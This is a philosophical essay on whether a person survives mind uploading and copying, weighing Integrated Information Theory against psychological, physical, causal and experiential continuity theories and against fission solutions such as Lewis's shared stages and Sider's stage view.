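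The example simplifies real brains, which also store long-term memories in the connections of the cortex, and some of those connections probably lie within the main complex. It still shows that the theories can track different things.

### Subjects without a self

The theories also differ about experiences without a sense of self, which IIT allows. Someone in deep meditation might have no thoughts about their past or future and still be a subject. This is not a serious problem for the psychological theory, because the meditator's beliefs and memories remain stored in the brain.

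A subject whose psychology has gone is a harder case. Suppose a disease slowly destroys the woman's memories and character but leaves her main complex largely intact. At first she has nearly 1,000 links from each day to the next. Eventually the number drops below 500, and on Parfit's definition the chain breaks. A patient in the same bed can still feel cold or pain, but a purely psychological theory implies that this patient is not the woman. Many people who dread dementia expect to still be there at the end of it. They may be mistaken, but a defender of the psychological theory would have to persuade them that the later suffering will be someone else's.

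A defender of the psychological theory could accept that someone is suffering and deny only that the sufferer is the same person. That would be consistent with treating "subject" and "person" as different ideas. It would also mean that you could know which person you are without knowing which experiences to fear.

### The joint rule

Despite these difficulties, there is an obvious way to combine the two theories. A successor is the woman only if:

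1. the successor is a substantial complex; and
2. the successor is psychologically continuous with her, through a suitable cause.

Chalmers comes close to the first condition when he says that if all that remained of him were an upload with no capacity for consciousness, then "arguably I do not exist at all". His word "capacity" is useful because someone in dreamless sleep is not a substantial complex either. We can apply the condition only when a successor is having experiences, and say that a sleeper persists because their brain can form such a complex again without anyone rebuilding it.

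If we accept the wide reading of causation, the rule gives these results:

| Candidate | Substantial complex | Psychologically continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Program on an ordinary computer | No | Yes, if dispositions are enough |
| Machine that matches an upload by coincidence | Yes | No |
| Stranger in the waiting room | Yes | No |
| Left neuromorphic upload | Yes | Yes |
| Right neuromorphic upload | Yes | Yes |

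Each condition excludes a candidate that the other might allow. IIT alone does not distinguish the matching machine from a real copy, and a program that feels nothing may qualify under a purely psychological theory. The rule also helps a proponent of IIT explain how a person can persist when the main complex jumps from one part of the brain to another. The new complex can belong to the same person if it draws on the same memories and plans, even if it shares no units with the old one. The subjects would be momentary, and psychological continuity would link them into a person.

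However, IIT does not imply the second condition, and the psychological theory does not specify how large Φ must be to satisfy the first. IIT also does not settle whether to read causation narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, neither upload qualifies and the woman has died.

We would also have to decide whether the links can pass through a period without a subject. If the woman's emulation spends a year on an ordinary computer before the staff move it to a neuromorphic machine, the new subject will seem to remember a year of conversations that nobody experienced. If she still has at least 500 direct links to the woman, we can treat the year as a long gap and count her as a successor. After forty years on the ordinary computer, few direct links might be left, and the chain would depend on thousands of days without a subject. We cannot tell from the two conditions whether those days count.

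The rule has a more basic problem when there are two neuromorphic uploads. Each is a substantial complex with 980 links to the woman's last day, so each meets both requirements. The rule is consistent if it states only what a successor must have to be her. If meeting both requirements were also enough, she would be identical to the left upload and to the right one, and the contradiction would return. Anyone who thinks she survived as only one of them therefore has to find some other difference between the two.

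## Causal and experiential continuity as the missing rule

Two successors can have the same psychology and still differ in an obvious way. After a non-destructive scan, one of them has the woman's living brain, which never stopped working, and the other has a machine that the staff switched on an hour ago. Psychological continuity ignores this difference if any reliable cause will do. Philosophers who think that it matters have proposed three kinds of rule:

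- She survives if her brain does, or whatever other hardware supports her mind.
- She survives if an unbroken causal process links each physical basis of her mind to the next, even if the hardware changes completely.
- She survives if her stream of experience continues, or at least her capacity for one.

In ordinary life these rules nearly always agree, because one brain keeps working and supports one person's experiences. Uploading separates them.

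### Keeping the same brain

Many philosophers who accept a psychological theory, including Unger, also think a person survives only if their brain continues. Weber suggests in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that this is the closest thing to a standard view. Suppose surgeons destroyed every part of your body except your brain, which they kept working normally. Your mental life would continue, so it is hard to deny that you would still exist. Thomas Nagel similarly called the brain "the only part of me whose destruction I could not possibly survive".

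Others think that a person is a whole organism. On the usual version of that view, when surgeons transplant a person's brain, the person stays behind with an empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer version on which the surgeons cut the organism down to the size of a brain, move it and give it new parts. On both versions, the woman dies if the staff slice up her brain and discard her body.

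A same-brain rule would help a proponent of IIT when the main complex jumps to a part of the cortex that shares no units with the old complex. Both complexes lie in one brain, so under this rule the person remains the same. But brains gradually replace most of their molecules, so the rule has to allow some replacement, and philosophers disagree about how much and how fast.

### Gradual replacement and copying

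Some people would refuse a destructive scan but would let surgeons replace their neurons one at a time. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference is irrational. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same physical network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom, so scan-and-copy doesn't produce a program on an ordinary computer. They leave aside cases in which the original brain survives.

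Their argument relies on an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement. A tiny device settles beside each neuron and learns to imitate it. Then someone flips a switch, and all the devices take over at once. The argument runs:

1. Scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement differ only in how far the new brain is from the old one, and distance makes no difference to survival.
2. Instantaneous and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and speed makes no difference to survival.
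3. Therefore, people survive both scan-and-copy and gradual replacement, or they survive neither.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive copying. They object that the person would have to get from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, and nothing else we know of moves like that.

Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement involves jumps too. A device cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function has to move by 10 to 100 microns. Across 100 billion neurons, even jumps of 10 microns add up to 1,000 kilometres. That total matters less than it seems to, because each function moves only a tiny distance and most of the brain stays where it is at every stage. Corabi and Schneider could therefore accept gradual replacement and reject both of the other procedures without contradicting the first premise,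 so the argument depends mainly on the second.

Wiley and Koene defend both premises with a dilemma. If speed mattered, there might be a sharp cutoff, so that replacing one more neuron per second would kill the patient. Without a cutoff, faster procedures would produce a blend, such as someone who was 30% the original person and 70% somebody new. They ask what it could mean to create 70% of a new identity, and how two brains with exactly the same atoms could contain different blends. They think it is simpler to suppose that speed doesn't matter. Even "gradual" replacement would have to be fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second.

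Wiley and Koene distinguish their argument from the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Everyone agrees about the two ends of that series, they answer, whereas the dispute about uploading is over whether the ends differ. The distinction is fair, but it also limits their argument, because if a boundary can be vague, the difficulty of locating it does not show that it isn't there.

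Their emphasis on identical products does not settle the question either, because, as Weber points out, a perfect duplicate of your future self would not even be a candidate for being you if nothing about you had caused it.

### Why speed might matter

Weber argues that the second premise conflicts with what we believe about ordinary objects. A car can survive years of repairs, but if mechanics throw away every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Most people would say the same about a tree that lost and regained all its cells in an instant. If so, the simpler theory treats people like other objects, and Wiley and Koene need a reason to make an exception.

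Weber's explanation is immanent causation, which is causation within one object rather than between objects. A lasting object helps to cause its own later states. If someone gathered the remains of a crumbled Michelangelo statue and put every grain back in its place, the result would only be a replica, because the old statue's states would not have led to the new one's in this way.

Weber illustrates the role of speed with an object made of 100 equal parts. A new part becomes an "old" part, fully incorporated into the object, after three units of time. If replacement is steady, the share of the next state that old parts cause is:

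I = 1 − w / T

Here w is the time a new part takes to become an old one, and T is the time needed to replace the whole object. Replacing one part per unit of time takes 100 units, so I is 97%. It is 85% at five parts per unit and 70% at ten. Replacing all the parts at once leaves no old ones, so I is zero. Weber concludes that people could survive gradual replacement but not instantaneous replacement or scan-and-copy.

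The model shows how speed could matter, but the result depends heavily on w, and Weber gives no estimate of w for a brain. Under IIT, an artificial neuron joins the main complex as soon as it has the right causal connections. If we therefore set w at 30 milliseconds, the length of one update, replacing a whole brain in a day gives a value of I above 99.9999%. To bring I down to 50%, the replacement would have to take only 60 milliseconds. Speed would then matter only for procedures that were almost instantaneous.

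It is also unclear which causes are internal. In instantaneous replacement, each device takes its state from the neuron beside it, so the old brain causes the first state of the new one. Weber treats this cause as external because the devices have not yet taken part in the brain's work. A critic could answer that the devices already belonged to the brain because they were connected to its neurons inside the same skull. Settling this requires knowing where one object ends and another begins, which is close to the original question.

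Weber accepts that at some speeds there may be no definite answer about whether the patient survived. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, finds this hard to accept because, from the inside, an upload must be either like falling asleep and waking up or like dying. Weber replies that our inability to imagine a borderline case of having experiences does not make borderline survival impossible. A proponent of IIT could agree, because the exclusion postulate requires each experience to be definite but does not require a definite answer about whose life the experience belongs to.

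### When the causal path leaves the hardware

If we don't require the same hardware, an unbroken causal process might still be enough. Wiley distinguishes four ways in which a procedure can be discontinuous:

| Procedure | Place | Matter | Time | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Freezing and reviving a brain | Continuous | Continuous | Broken | Broken |
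| Instant teleportation using new matter | Broken | Broken | Continuous | Continuous |
| Scan-and-copy | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

None of these breaks has to interrupt the causal path. In scan-and-copy, the brain determines what the scanner records, the record stays the same in storage, and the staff use it to set up the new machine. If any reliable chain of causes is enough, the woman's connection to her upload is unbroken. However, she has the same connection to every other upload made from the record.

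We could require the causal process to stay within one lasting object, but that would bring back the same-hardware rule. A compromise would be to require the mind's processing to continue at every stage. This would exclude the stored record, which does no processing, but allow surgeons to transfer a brain's work to a distant machine one neuron at a time. It would also imply that if doctors froze a patient's brain and later revived it, the revived patient would be a new person, which many people would reject. And it would not prevent a tie, because surgeons could transfer each neuron's work to two artificial neurons at once.

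### Following the stream

A different approach follows experience instead of its causes. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne argue that personal identity depends on phenomenal continuity (the continuity of experience), not on psychological continuity. Dainton develops this into a full theory in *The Phenomenal Self*. He thinks we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes as long as our streams of consciousness continue. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews places the theory in the tradition of Locke, who held that consciousness could carry a person's identity through changes of body or soul.

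Suppose the woman is listening to a long note on a cello while technicians erase her memories and alter her character. If the experience of the note continues without a break, it is hard to say when she stopped hearing it and somebody else began. Unlike a purely psychological theory, the stream rule also allows her to survive severe dementia.

Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, objects that a subject of experience is not necessarily a person, and that continuity of experience is not enough to survive as the same person. The listener might continue as a subject even if the person with the woman's memories and plans no longer existed. In that case, she could use the stream rule to work out which pains to fear, but perhaps not who should answer for a fraud she committed.

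Experiential continuity also raises a problem of evidence. Gäb cares about whether future experiences will have "mineness", the quality that makes it immediately clear to him that an experience is his own. He says we have no theory of what mineness depends on. His upload would remember his past and insist that it was him either way, so he calls uploading "a shot in the dark". A stream of experience could therefore be what matters in survival even if nobody outside could tell whether it had continued.

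### The gap in dreamless sleep

If survival required experience at every moment, people would not survive dreamless sleep. Tononi and Koch say that interactions between regions of the cortex become weaker and more stereotyped in deep sleep. Researchers have tested this by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recording its electrical response. The response is complex and widespread in conscious people, but when consciousness fades, it either stays local or spreads in a simple, uniform way. These results fit IIT's claim that the main complex breaks up and later re-forms, although the test does not measure φs itself. If that claim is right, people do not survive dreamless sleep by having faint experiences throughout it.

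Philosophers call this the bridge problem. Galen Strawson accepts that a subject lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of experience, which implies that the subject who booked the woman's scan ended when she next slept dreamlessly. Johan Gustafsson has suggested that a stream can continue through dreamless sleep, because we may experience the last moment before sleep together with the first one after it. This would be hard to check, since people who have just woken are often confused and quickly forget their dreams. It also conflicts with IIT, which treats the two experiences as separate structures.

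The more common solution requires only the capacity for a stream of consciousness. Wiley notes that Dainton and Bayne deal with sleep this way. A sleeping brain can still produce experiences when something wakes it, so the sleeper survives.

IIT does not measure this capacity. As Barrett and colleagues explain, φs concerns what a system's current state specifies about its states one time step earlier and later. On that scale, the sleeping cortex can do little as a whole. To say that it could be conscious, we have to consider how it would work after the chemistry of waking had returned. This longer-term sense of "could" needs limits. Engineers could assemble a warehouse full of electronic parts into something that supports a subject, but the unassembled parts are not a sleeping subject. The capacity has to belong to something that is already built and only needs a trigger.

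We also need to know when a later capacity is the same as an earlier one. Matt Duncan says the two must share physical parts that could produce consciousness by themselves. A chain of such links can connect capacities that have no parts in common. Dainton counts two capacities as the same if they would have produced experiences in a single stream had both been active.

### Is a paused upload asleep?

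Under IIT, an upload that is silent but ready to respond is still a subject, so its silence interrupts experience less than dreamless sleep does.

Locking every circuit in an upload is more serious than sleep. A sleeper's neurons still affect one another, and an alarm can wake the sleeper. Nothing can wake a locked upload until its circuits are free to respond again, so it seems to have lost its capacity for experience.

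Dainton and Bayne reply to cases like this by saying that a person can survive through a second-order capacity, which something has if it will regain its capacity for experience when left to itself in normal conditions. This covers a coma patient whose brain repairs itself. But suppose the staff can unlock the upload either with an automatic timer or by pressing a button. On this view, the upload survives if they use the timer, but if they use the button, it lacks the second-order capacity and whoever wakes up is someone new. It is hard to believe that the type of switch could determine whether the upload survives.

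Dainton therefore considers a weaker requirement, under which a "defective" capacity is enough if fairly minor changes would restore it. Pressing a button is a minor change, so the locked machine keeps the upload's capacity. A blank machine does not have that capacity, because someone would first have to give the machine the settings of an entire brain.

The capacity rule can still disagree with the same-hardware rule. Suppose the staff wipe all the settings from the old machine and restore them from the record an hour later. The upload can survive this under the same-hardware rule, but probably not under the capacity rule, because the machine is blank for an hour and restoring every setting is more than a minor repair. Restarting the old machine is therefore like waking a sleeper or a coma patient only if its settings have stayed intact.

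### Overlapping experiences and exclusion

The stream rule also needs an account of what joins one experience to the next. Dainton uses co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that we have together. Suppose a cellist plays the notes C, D and E. You hear D following C, and then E following D. On his view, your experience of D is part of both stretches of experience, so they overlap. You may never experience the first and last notes of a long melody together, but a chain of overlapping stretches connects your experiences of them.

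This model is extensional, meaning that an experience that seems to last half a second takes up half a second of clock time. One experience might run from 0 to 0.5 seconds and the next from 0.25 to 0.75 seconds, so they would share everything between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds.

IIT does not allow this. According to Tononi and Koch, an experience lasts perhaps a tenth of a second, and no shorter or longer experiences exist alongside it. *In search of lost time* (Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, 2022) quotes a footnote in which Tononi and Koch tentatively extend this reasoning to successive experiences. If two experiences involve some of the same mechanisms, they should occupy separate periods of time, or we would count the same causes twice. The apparently continuous stream of experience would then be a series of "snapshots".

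Singhal and colleagues object that this makes continuity an illusion, which is awkward for a theory that identifies experience with physical structure. They give the example of three beats separated by noise. We hear one beat following another, but a series of snapshots would go from beat to noise to beat.

IIT's proponents have a partial answer, which is that a single snapshot of a directed grid can contain a stretch of felt time. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) model a grid with seven units. If each unit corresponds to about 30 milliseconds, a single state could support an experience that seems to last about 210 milliseconds. They predict that longer grids would support longer stretches, so hearing three beats over one second might need about 33 units. This could explain how we hear a rhythm within one snapshot, but not what connects that snapshot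 to the next.

Two successive snapshots in the seven-unit model would have about 180 milliseconds of felt time in common, but this part would be only qualitatively the same, not numerically the same. Each snapshot would contain its own experience of D, just as two prints of a photograph each contain their own image of a face. Dainton's account requires a single experience that belongs to both. Comolatti and colleagues say it is unclear what it would mean for parts of an experience to overlap physically across clock time. In IIT, the relations that hold an experience together are overlaps between causes and effects within one system in its current state.

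A defender of the stream rule could require only that experiences have similar contents, rather than share parts. But this test has the same weakness as comparing structures, because exact copies and coincidental matches would qualify. We could exclude the coincidences by requiring the earlier experience to cause the later one, but the rule would then be a version of causal continuity, since no experience would run from one snapshot into the next.

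The other possibility is to change IIT. Singhal and colleagues propose adding an axiom about time, but a proponent of IIT who accepts that some experiences have no sense of time has good reason to reject it.

Dainton's shared parts and IIT's exclusion postulate therefore cannot both be right. Only some versions of the capacity rule are consistent with exclusion. The conflict returns if two capacities are the same because they would have produced overlapping experiences, but not if they are the same because they share working hardware, as Duncan suggests. A proponent of IIT could then say that subjects are momentary and that a person lasts as long as the capacity to produce them. The drawback is that survival would no longer depend on one experience flowing into another, which was the main attraction of the stream rule.

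### The rules applied to uploads

The table shows which successors meet each rule. "Both" means that two successors qualify equally, though they cannot both be identical to the original. The stream column uses Dainton's account and assumes that subjects stay awake unless the procedure prevents it. The capacity column allows for minor repairs.

| Procedure | Same hardware | Any unbroken causal path | Unbroken stream | Continuing capacity |
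|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, two machines | Neither | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Non-destructive scan, one machine | Woman's brain | Both | Woman's brain | Woman's brain |
| Upload paused, old machine restarted and new one started | Old machine | Both | Neither | Old machine |
| Upload paused, two new machines started | Neither | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Upload divided in half | Both | Both | Both | Both |

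After a non-destructive scan, every rule except the permissive causal one favours the woman with the living brain over the upload. Those rules also support Chalmers's pessimist, because the upload lacks her hardware, her stream of consciousness and her capacity whether or not her brain still exists.

This answer implies that the woman is dead after a destructive scan, even if the staff make only one upload and it works perfectly. Anyone who believes that a single upload would be her has to accept a more permissive rule. Two fresh copies would then qualify equally, and no rule in the table selects one of them.

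The divided machine is a harder case because nobody makes a copy. Each half keeps half of the original hardware and continues to work while the engineers weaken the links. Since people can survive with half a brain, half of the hardware may be enough for the upload to survive, and both halves would then qualify as its continuation. On Dainton's account, the upload's last undivided experience could flow into the first experience of each half, so experiential continuity does not decide between them.

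## Two equal successors: ways to keep identity consistent

When two successors meet a rule of continuity equally well, treating that rule as enough for identity leads to a contradiction. Some philosophers avoid this by adding a condition that the two successors cannot both meet. Others revise their view of what a person is, and a few deny that identity depends on continuity. We can test each proposal on the destructive scan, where the staff start both neuromorphic machines at noon.

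### The no-branching clause

A common repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Shoemaker, Parfit and Unger, is to add a second condition to psychological continuity. Someone at a later time is the woman if and only if:

1. they are psychologically continuous with her; and
2. nobody else at that time is.

Neither upload meets the second condition, so the woman ceases to exist and two new people begin. There is one person before the copy and two afterwards, which matches IIT's count, making three in total.

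We have to know that the uploads are two people before we can apply the clause. This doesn't make it circular, because how many people there are is the population question, which we can answer without knowing who anyone used to be. IIT could help, because it implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would not be a substantial subject and so might not count as a rival.

The clause has a strange result when the scan is harmless. If copying preserves psychological continuity, the woman would cease to exist when the staff started a single upload, even if she was drinking coffee in the waiting room. A defender could reply that this doesn't require anything to happen to her body, just as a girl stops being an only child when her brother is born. But being alive does not seem to depend on other people in the way that being an only child does.

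Timing causes another problem. Suppose the staff start the left machine at noon and the right one at 1 pm. The clause then implies all of the following:

- The left upload at 12:30 is the woman, because nobody else is continuous with her yet.
- The left upload at 1:30 is the left upload at 12:30. The right upload came from the old record, so it inherited nothing from the left upload's first half-hour.
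- The left upload at 1:30 is not the woman, because by then there are two candidates.

These cannot all be true, because identity is transitive. A defender could give either of two answers, both hard to believe. One is that a new person replaces the old one in the left machine at 1 pm, although nothing in that machine has changed. The other is that the left upload was never the woman, because someone would later press a switch.

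### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from 1981, allows one successor to beat another. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, set it out as a series of questions about the later time:

1. Does anything continue the original person? If not, the person no longer exists.
2. Is any continuer close enough to be that person? If not, the person no longer exists.
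3. Is one of them clearly the closest? If so, that one is the person. If there is a tie, neither is.

Two perfect uploads are equally close to the woman, so she ceases to exist and the numbers are the same as under the no-branching clause. But the theory handles a harmless scan better than that clause does. The woman in the waiting room has her original brain as well as her memories, so she is closer than the upload and survives. The theory can also handle the staggered start if an hour's head start is enough to make the left upload the closest.

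The difficulty is that a person's survival may then depend on damage to someone else. Suppose a lead of 50 psychological links is decisive. If the left upload has 980 links to the woman and the right has 940, they tie and she does not survive. If a technician accidentally destroys 20 of the right upload's links, she survives as the left upload. She could even arrange her survival by bribing someone to damage the right upload.

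Nozick thought that the weight each person gives to memory, body and other factors in judging closeness helps to determine who they are, so two people could give different answers to the same case and both be correct. This breaks the tie between the uploads only if the woman gives weight to some difference between them. She could decide to favor the upload on the left side of the room, but Nozick did not expect people to accept an arbitrary decision about what counts as themselves.

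### Lewis's two people with a shared past

David Lewis rejected the assumption that only one person entered the clinic. On his view, people extend through time as roads extend through space, and they have short temporal parts called stages. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis describes a stage as a physical object that walks, talks and thinks, but is brief and begins and ends abruptly. A person is a collection of stages that are all psychologically continuous with one another, and it includes every stage that is continuous with all the others in it.

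Let W be the stages before the scan, L the stages in the left machine and R the stages in the right one. We can then check each possible collection:

- **W alone** is not a person, because it leaves out stages that are continuous with all of W.
- **W and L** together are a person.
- **W and R** together are a person.
- **W, L and R** together are not a person, because no stage in L is continuous with any stage in R.

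There are therefore two people throughout the story. Both took the taxi and signed the form, and neither dies. The contradiction does not arise, because "the woman" never referred to a single person who would have to be identical to both uploads.

Lewis applies this reasoning to the mind backups in Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A system records your mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats the moment of recording as the moment of fission. One person dies in the accident, while another, who shared that person's life up to the recording, continues in the new body after a gap.

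So the number of people in the taxi depends on what the clinic does later. If the staff make ten uploads, ten people took the taxi. If someone finds the record fifty years later and starts another upload from it, eleven people took the taxi.

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, finds it preposterous that two people could be in one place before a fission. He asks where the second person would be if he were alone in his room and about to divide, and why two people who each weigh 150 pounds wouldn't weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis can answer the question about weight, because the two people share a single stage, which should be weighed only once. But he also has to explain why almost anyone would say there was one person in the room.

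His explanation is that we do not always count by identity. Suppose that two roads merge for a stretch, and Jane has to cross that stretch on her way somewhere. If she asks how many roads she must cross, we should say one. We are treating the roads as one because they coincide where she crosses. Similarly, two people are "identical at a time" if they have the same stage at that time:

| When we count | By identity | By identity at that time |
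|---|---|---|
| In the taxi | 2 | 1 |
| After both machines start | 2 | 2 |

Sider replies that counting by anything except identity is not really counting. If someone telephoned to say that there were two people in his room, and then explained that there was only one "counting by identity-at-the-present-time", he would ask how many numerically distinct people there were, and Lewis would have to answer two. Parfit quotes Lewis's admission that the one person before fission is "really two non-identical persons".

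Sider also explains the roads differently. Suppose Jane crosses what look like three roads but are one winding road whose parts join up miles away. "Three" is still the helpful answer to how many roads she crossed, although counting by identity and counting by identity along her path both give one. Sider concludes that we were counting road segments all along. This seems right about Jane, and it suggests that we may be counting stages when we count the people in a room.

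### Whether Lewis's view conflicts with exclusion

According to IIT, there is one substantial subject in the taxi, and the exclusion postulate rules out two subjects sharing any units. According to Lewis, there are two people in the taxi, and they share a whole brain. Whether these claims conflict depends on what a subject is in IIT.

If the subjects IIT counts are stages, its count does not conflict with Lewis's. The taxi contains one main complex, one experience and one stage, and that stage belongs to two people. Lewis writes that the shared stage "does the thinking for both", so he does not need a second stream of thought. When he counts people by identity at a time, he gets the number of stages that exist then, which is one in the taxi and two in the clinic, as in IIT. The two counts can differ at other times, because a person in dreamless sleep still has a stage but, according to IIT,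 is not a substantial subject.

This reading also explains why the woman cannot find out which upload she will be. According to Lewis, if two persons share a stage in which the thought "let me survive" occurs, they share that one thought, so "me" cannot refer to a different person for each of them. Unless "me" refers to the stage itself, the thought rests on the false assumption that only one person is thinking it.

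If IIT counts persons, however, the conflict returns, because the two people in the taxi have all the same units at that moment, which exclusion forbids. We can also compare two histories that are the same until the clinic starts one upload in the first and two in the second. The transition probability matrix T and the present state u are the same during both taxi rides, so IIT's count, N = f(T, u), must be one in both histories. Lewis's count by identity is one in the first and two in the second, and no calculation that uses only T and u could produce this difference.

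A proponent of IIT who wants to adopt Lewis's view should therefore say that persons are made of subjects but are not themselves subjects. This fits the theory's suggestion that an experience lasts for about 30 milliseconds. A person would be in pain because their present stage is in pain, as a road can be icy because one stretch of it is. But the proponent could not accept Lewis's view that person-stages can consist of shorter person-stages, because exclusion permits only one time scale for subjects.

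Some philosophers doubt that stages exist. Lewis argues that a stage could appear from nowhere and vanish, and that another exactly like it could appear next. A whole world could consist of such stages and match ours in every local quality and causal relation. He thinks nothing else could distinguish the two worlds, so ours must consist of stages too. Someone who believes people are wholly present at each moment will probably reject that last step. IIT gives a separate reason to believe in brief subjects, but no reason to think they are parts of longer persons.

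### People as stages

Sider accepts Lewis's stages and the longer collections of them, but he thinks people are usually the stages. There was one stage in the taxi, so he counts one person there.

This seems to imply that nobody was ever a child or will be alive tomorrow. Sider avoids that result by changing the analysis of tense. "She will be in pain" means that she has a suitable link to some later stage that is in pain. For the woman just before the scan, this gives:

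- **"She will be the left upload"** is true, because she has the link to a later stage that is the left upload.
- **"She will be the right upload"** is true for the same reason.
- **"She will be both uploads at once"** is false, because no later stage is both.

The contradiction arises only if she is identical to each upload. She is not identical to either, and transitivity does not apply to "will be". The left upload can truthfully say "I was that woman" but not "I am that woman".

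John Perry's objection to this kind of view was that the events in his future will happen to him, not merely to someone else with the same name. Sider replies that the woman herself has the property of going to be in pain, even though another stage helps explain why she has it. He admits the analysis is surprising but thinks common sense requires only that people have pasts and futures, not any particular account of what this involves.

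The stage view suits IIT unusually well. A subject could last for one state of a complex, and IIT's proponents could still say truthfully that someone will wake up tomorrow. But IIT would need to get the link between stages from elsewhere, and Sider leaves open whether that link is memory, bodily continuity or something we cannot analyse. Because the stage view allows the link to branch, any of the continuity rules could supply it without contradiction.

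The view works less well when we count over a period. Sider admits that if time is continuous, there are infinitely many stages between any two moments, so infinitely many people have sat in his office during the last hour. With IIT's 30-millisecond subjects, there would be 120,000 for each person who stayed awake in the office for the hour, which is finite but still absurd. Sider therefore allows "person" to refer to Lewis's longer collections when we count this way. He thinks this weakens the view but does not defeat it.

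The woman may find the answer about her future less helpful. If only the left upload is in pain at noon tomorrow, she will be in pain at noon, and she will also be free of pain at noon. Both statements are true because she has two futures, but she cannot work out from them what to expect.

### A further fact

On the simple view, psychological and physical continuity are only evidence of identity. Roderick Chisholm, Trenton Merricks and others hold that whether someone is the woman is a basic fact that her memories or brain cannot explain. Some versions add a soul, while on others identity does not consist in anything else. The left upload could therefore be the woman and the right one a newcomer, even if no test could distinguish them. There would then be one person before the copy, two afterwards and two in total. If neither upload were the woman, the total would be three.

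The obvious objection is that nothing seems to make "left" the correct answer rather than "right". A defender can reply that this objection assumes identity needs an explanation. The reply is consistent, but it means nobody could know which upload was her, including the uploads themselves, who would both feel certain that they were. It also fits badly with IIT, which uses causal power as the criterion for existence. A further fact that never affected either machine would not meet that criterion.

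Many people are drawn to the simple view because they think there must be an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this. Suppose it were indeterminate whether the woman is the left upload. It is not indeterminate whether she is herself, so she and the left upload would differ in at least one respect. By Leibniz's Law they would not be identical, and there would be an answer after all. But the same argument applies to the right upload, so even if it works, it supports the view that she is neither upload over the view that she is one of them and we can't tell which.

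The next table compares the numbers for the destructive scan.

| View | Before | After | Whole story | Is either upload the woman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT's count of substantial subjects | 1 | 2 | Needs a rule of persistence | Left open |
| No-branching clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | Neither |
| Closest continuer | 1 | 2 | 3 | Neither, because they tie |
| Lewis, counting by identity | 2 | 2 | 2 | Each shares her past |
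| Lewis, counting by identity at a time | 1 | 2 | Does not apply | Each shares her past |
| Stage view | 1 | 2 | 2, if we count longer collections | She will be each |
| Simple view | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | At most one, but we cannot tell which |

IIT's numbers before and after the copy therefore count against only one row, and only if persons are subjects.

### Exclusion and the no-branching clause

The no-branching clause and the closest continuer theory make the woman's survival depend on whether somebody else exists. Some philosophers, including Harold Noonan and Wiggins, think this is impossible. In their view, whether two stages belong to one person can depend only on those stages and how they are related. Exclusion breaks a similar rule about consciousness. As Blackmon complains, it makes whether a set of units is a subject depend on whether an overlapping set has a higher φs.

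Blackmon reports Hedda Hassel Mørch's finding that a proponent of IIT cannot consistently hold all three of these claims: consciousness is intrinsic, conscious systems never overlap, and more basic properties constitute consciousness. We can make three matching claims about persons: identity depends only on the earlier and later person, persons never share stages, and continuity constitutes identity. If a person has two equal successors, these claims cannot all be true, and the ways to keep identity consistent differ in which claim we give up.

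| Claim to give up | Consciousness | Persons |
|---|---|---|
| Other things make no difference | IIT, on Blackmon's reading | No-branching clause, closest continuer |
| There is no overlap | Blackmon | Lewis |
| Something more basic constitutes it | Mørch | Simple view |

A proponent of IIT who accepts exclusion cannot reject the no-branching clause just because it makes one individual depend on another, since exclusion does too. They could reply that exclusion is a special case because it applies to systems that share units, while the two uploads share none and could be on different planets.

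But the uploads do compete for the woman's past. Suppose we treat a person as a series of subjects. One candidate series runs from the woman to the left upload, and another from her to the right upload. They overlap because both contain her whole life before the scan. If they are equally good, IIT's rule for ties would eliminate both. The best remaining candidates would be the woman's life by itself, the left upload's and the right upload's. That gives three people, as the no-branching clause does. If one series were better, it would win, as in Nozick's theory.

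This extends exclusion rather than following from it, because IIT has no measure of how unified a series of subjects is. Still, it shows that the clause is closer to the reasoning behind IIT than it first appears.

The proponent has a better objection about time. Under IIT, the matrix and state at noon are enough to determine how many subjects exist at noon. But in the staggered case, under one version of the no-branching clause, whether the left upload was the woman at 12:30 depends on what happens at 1 pm. Someone can consistently accept that present surroundings matter and deny that the future does.

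On the other hand, exclusion has a more drastic effect than the clause. When a larger complex absorbs a brain, the original subject's experience ends. If the staff start a second upload, the left upload's experience continues as before, and all that changes is whose experience it is. It would be odd to accept that surroundings can remove an experience but deny that they can affect who has it.

### What people say about fission

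Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), ran six online experiments to test whether everyone finds it absurd for one person to be in two places, as philosophers often assume. In the first, 100 Americans read about Derek, who uses a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Of those who read the double version, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets at the end.

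The results were similar when surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, with 73% of participants saying that he hugged both women. Three later experiments used longer stories in which Derek's clothes or his children were waiting on the two planets. Between 77% and 80% said that he fetched them from both planets, even when the travellers stayed for a week or when one gained weight and the other lost it. Only 14% to 18% said that someone else had fetched them from both, the answer that the no-branching clause requires.

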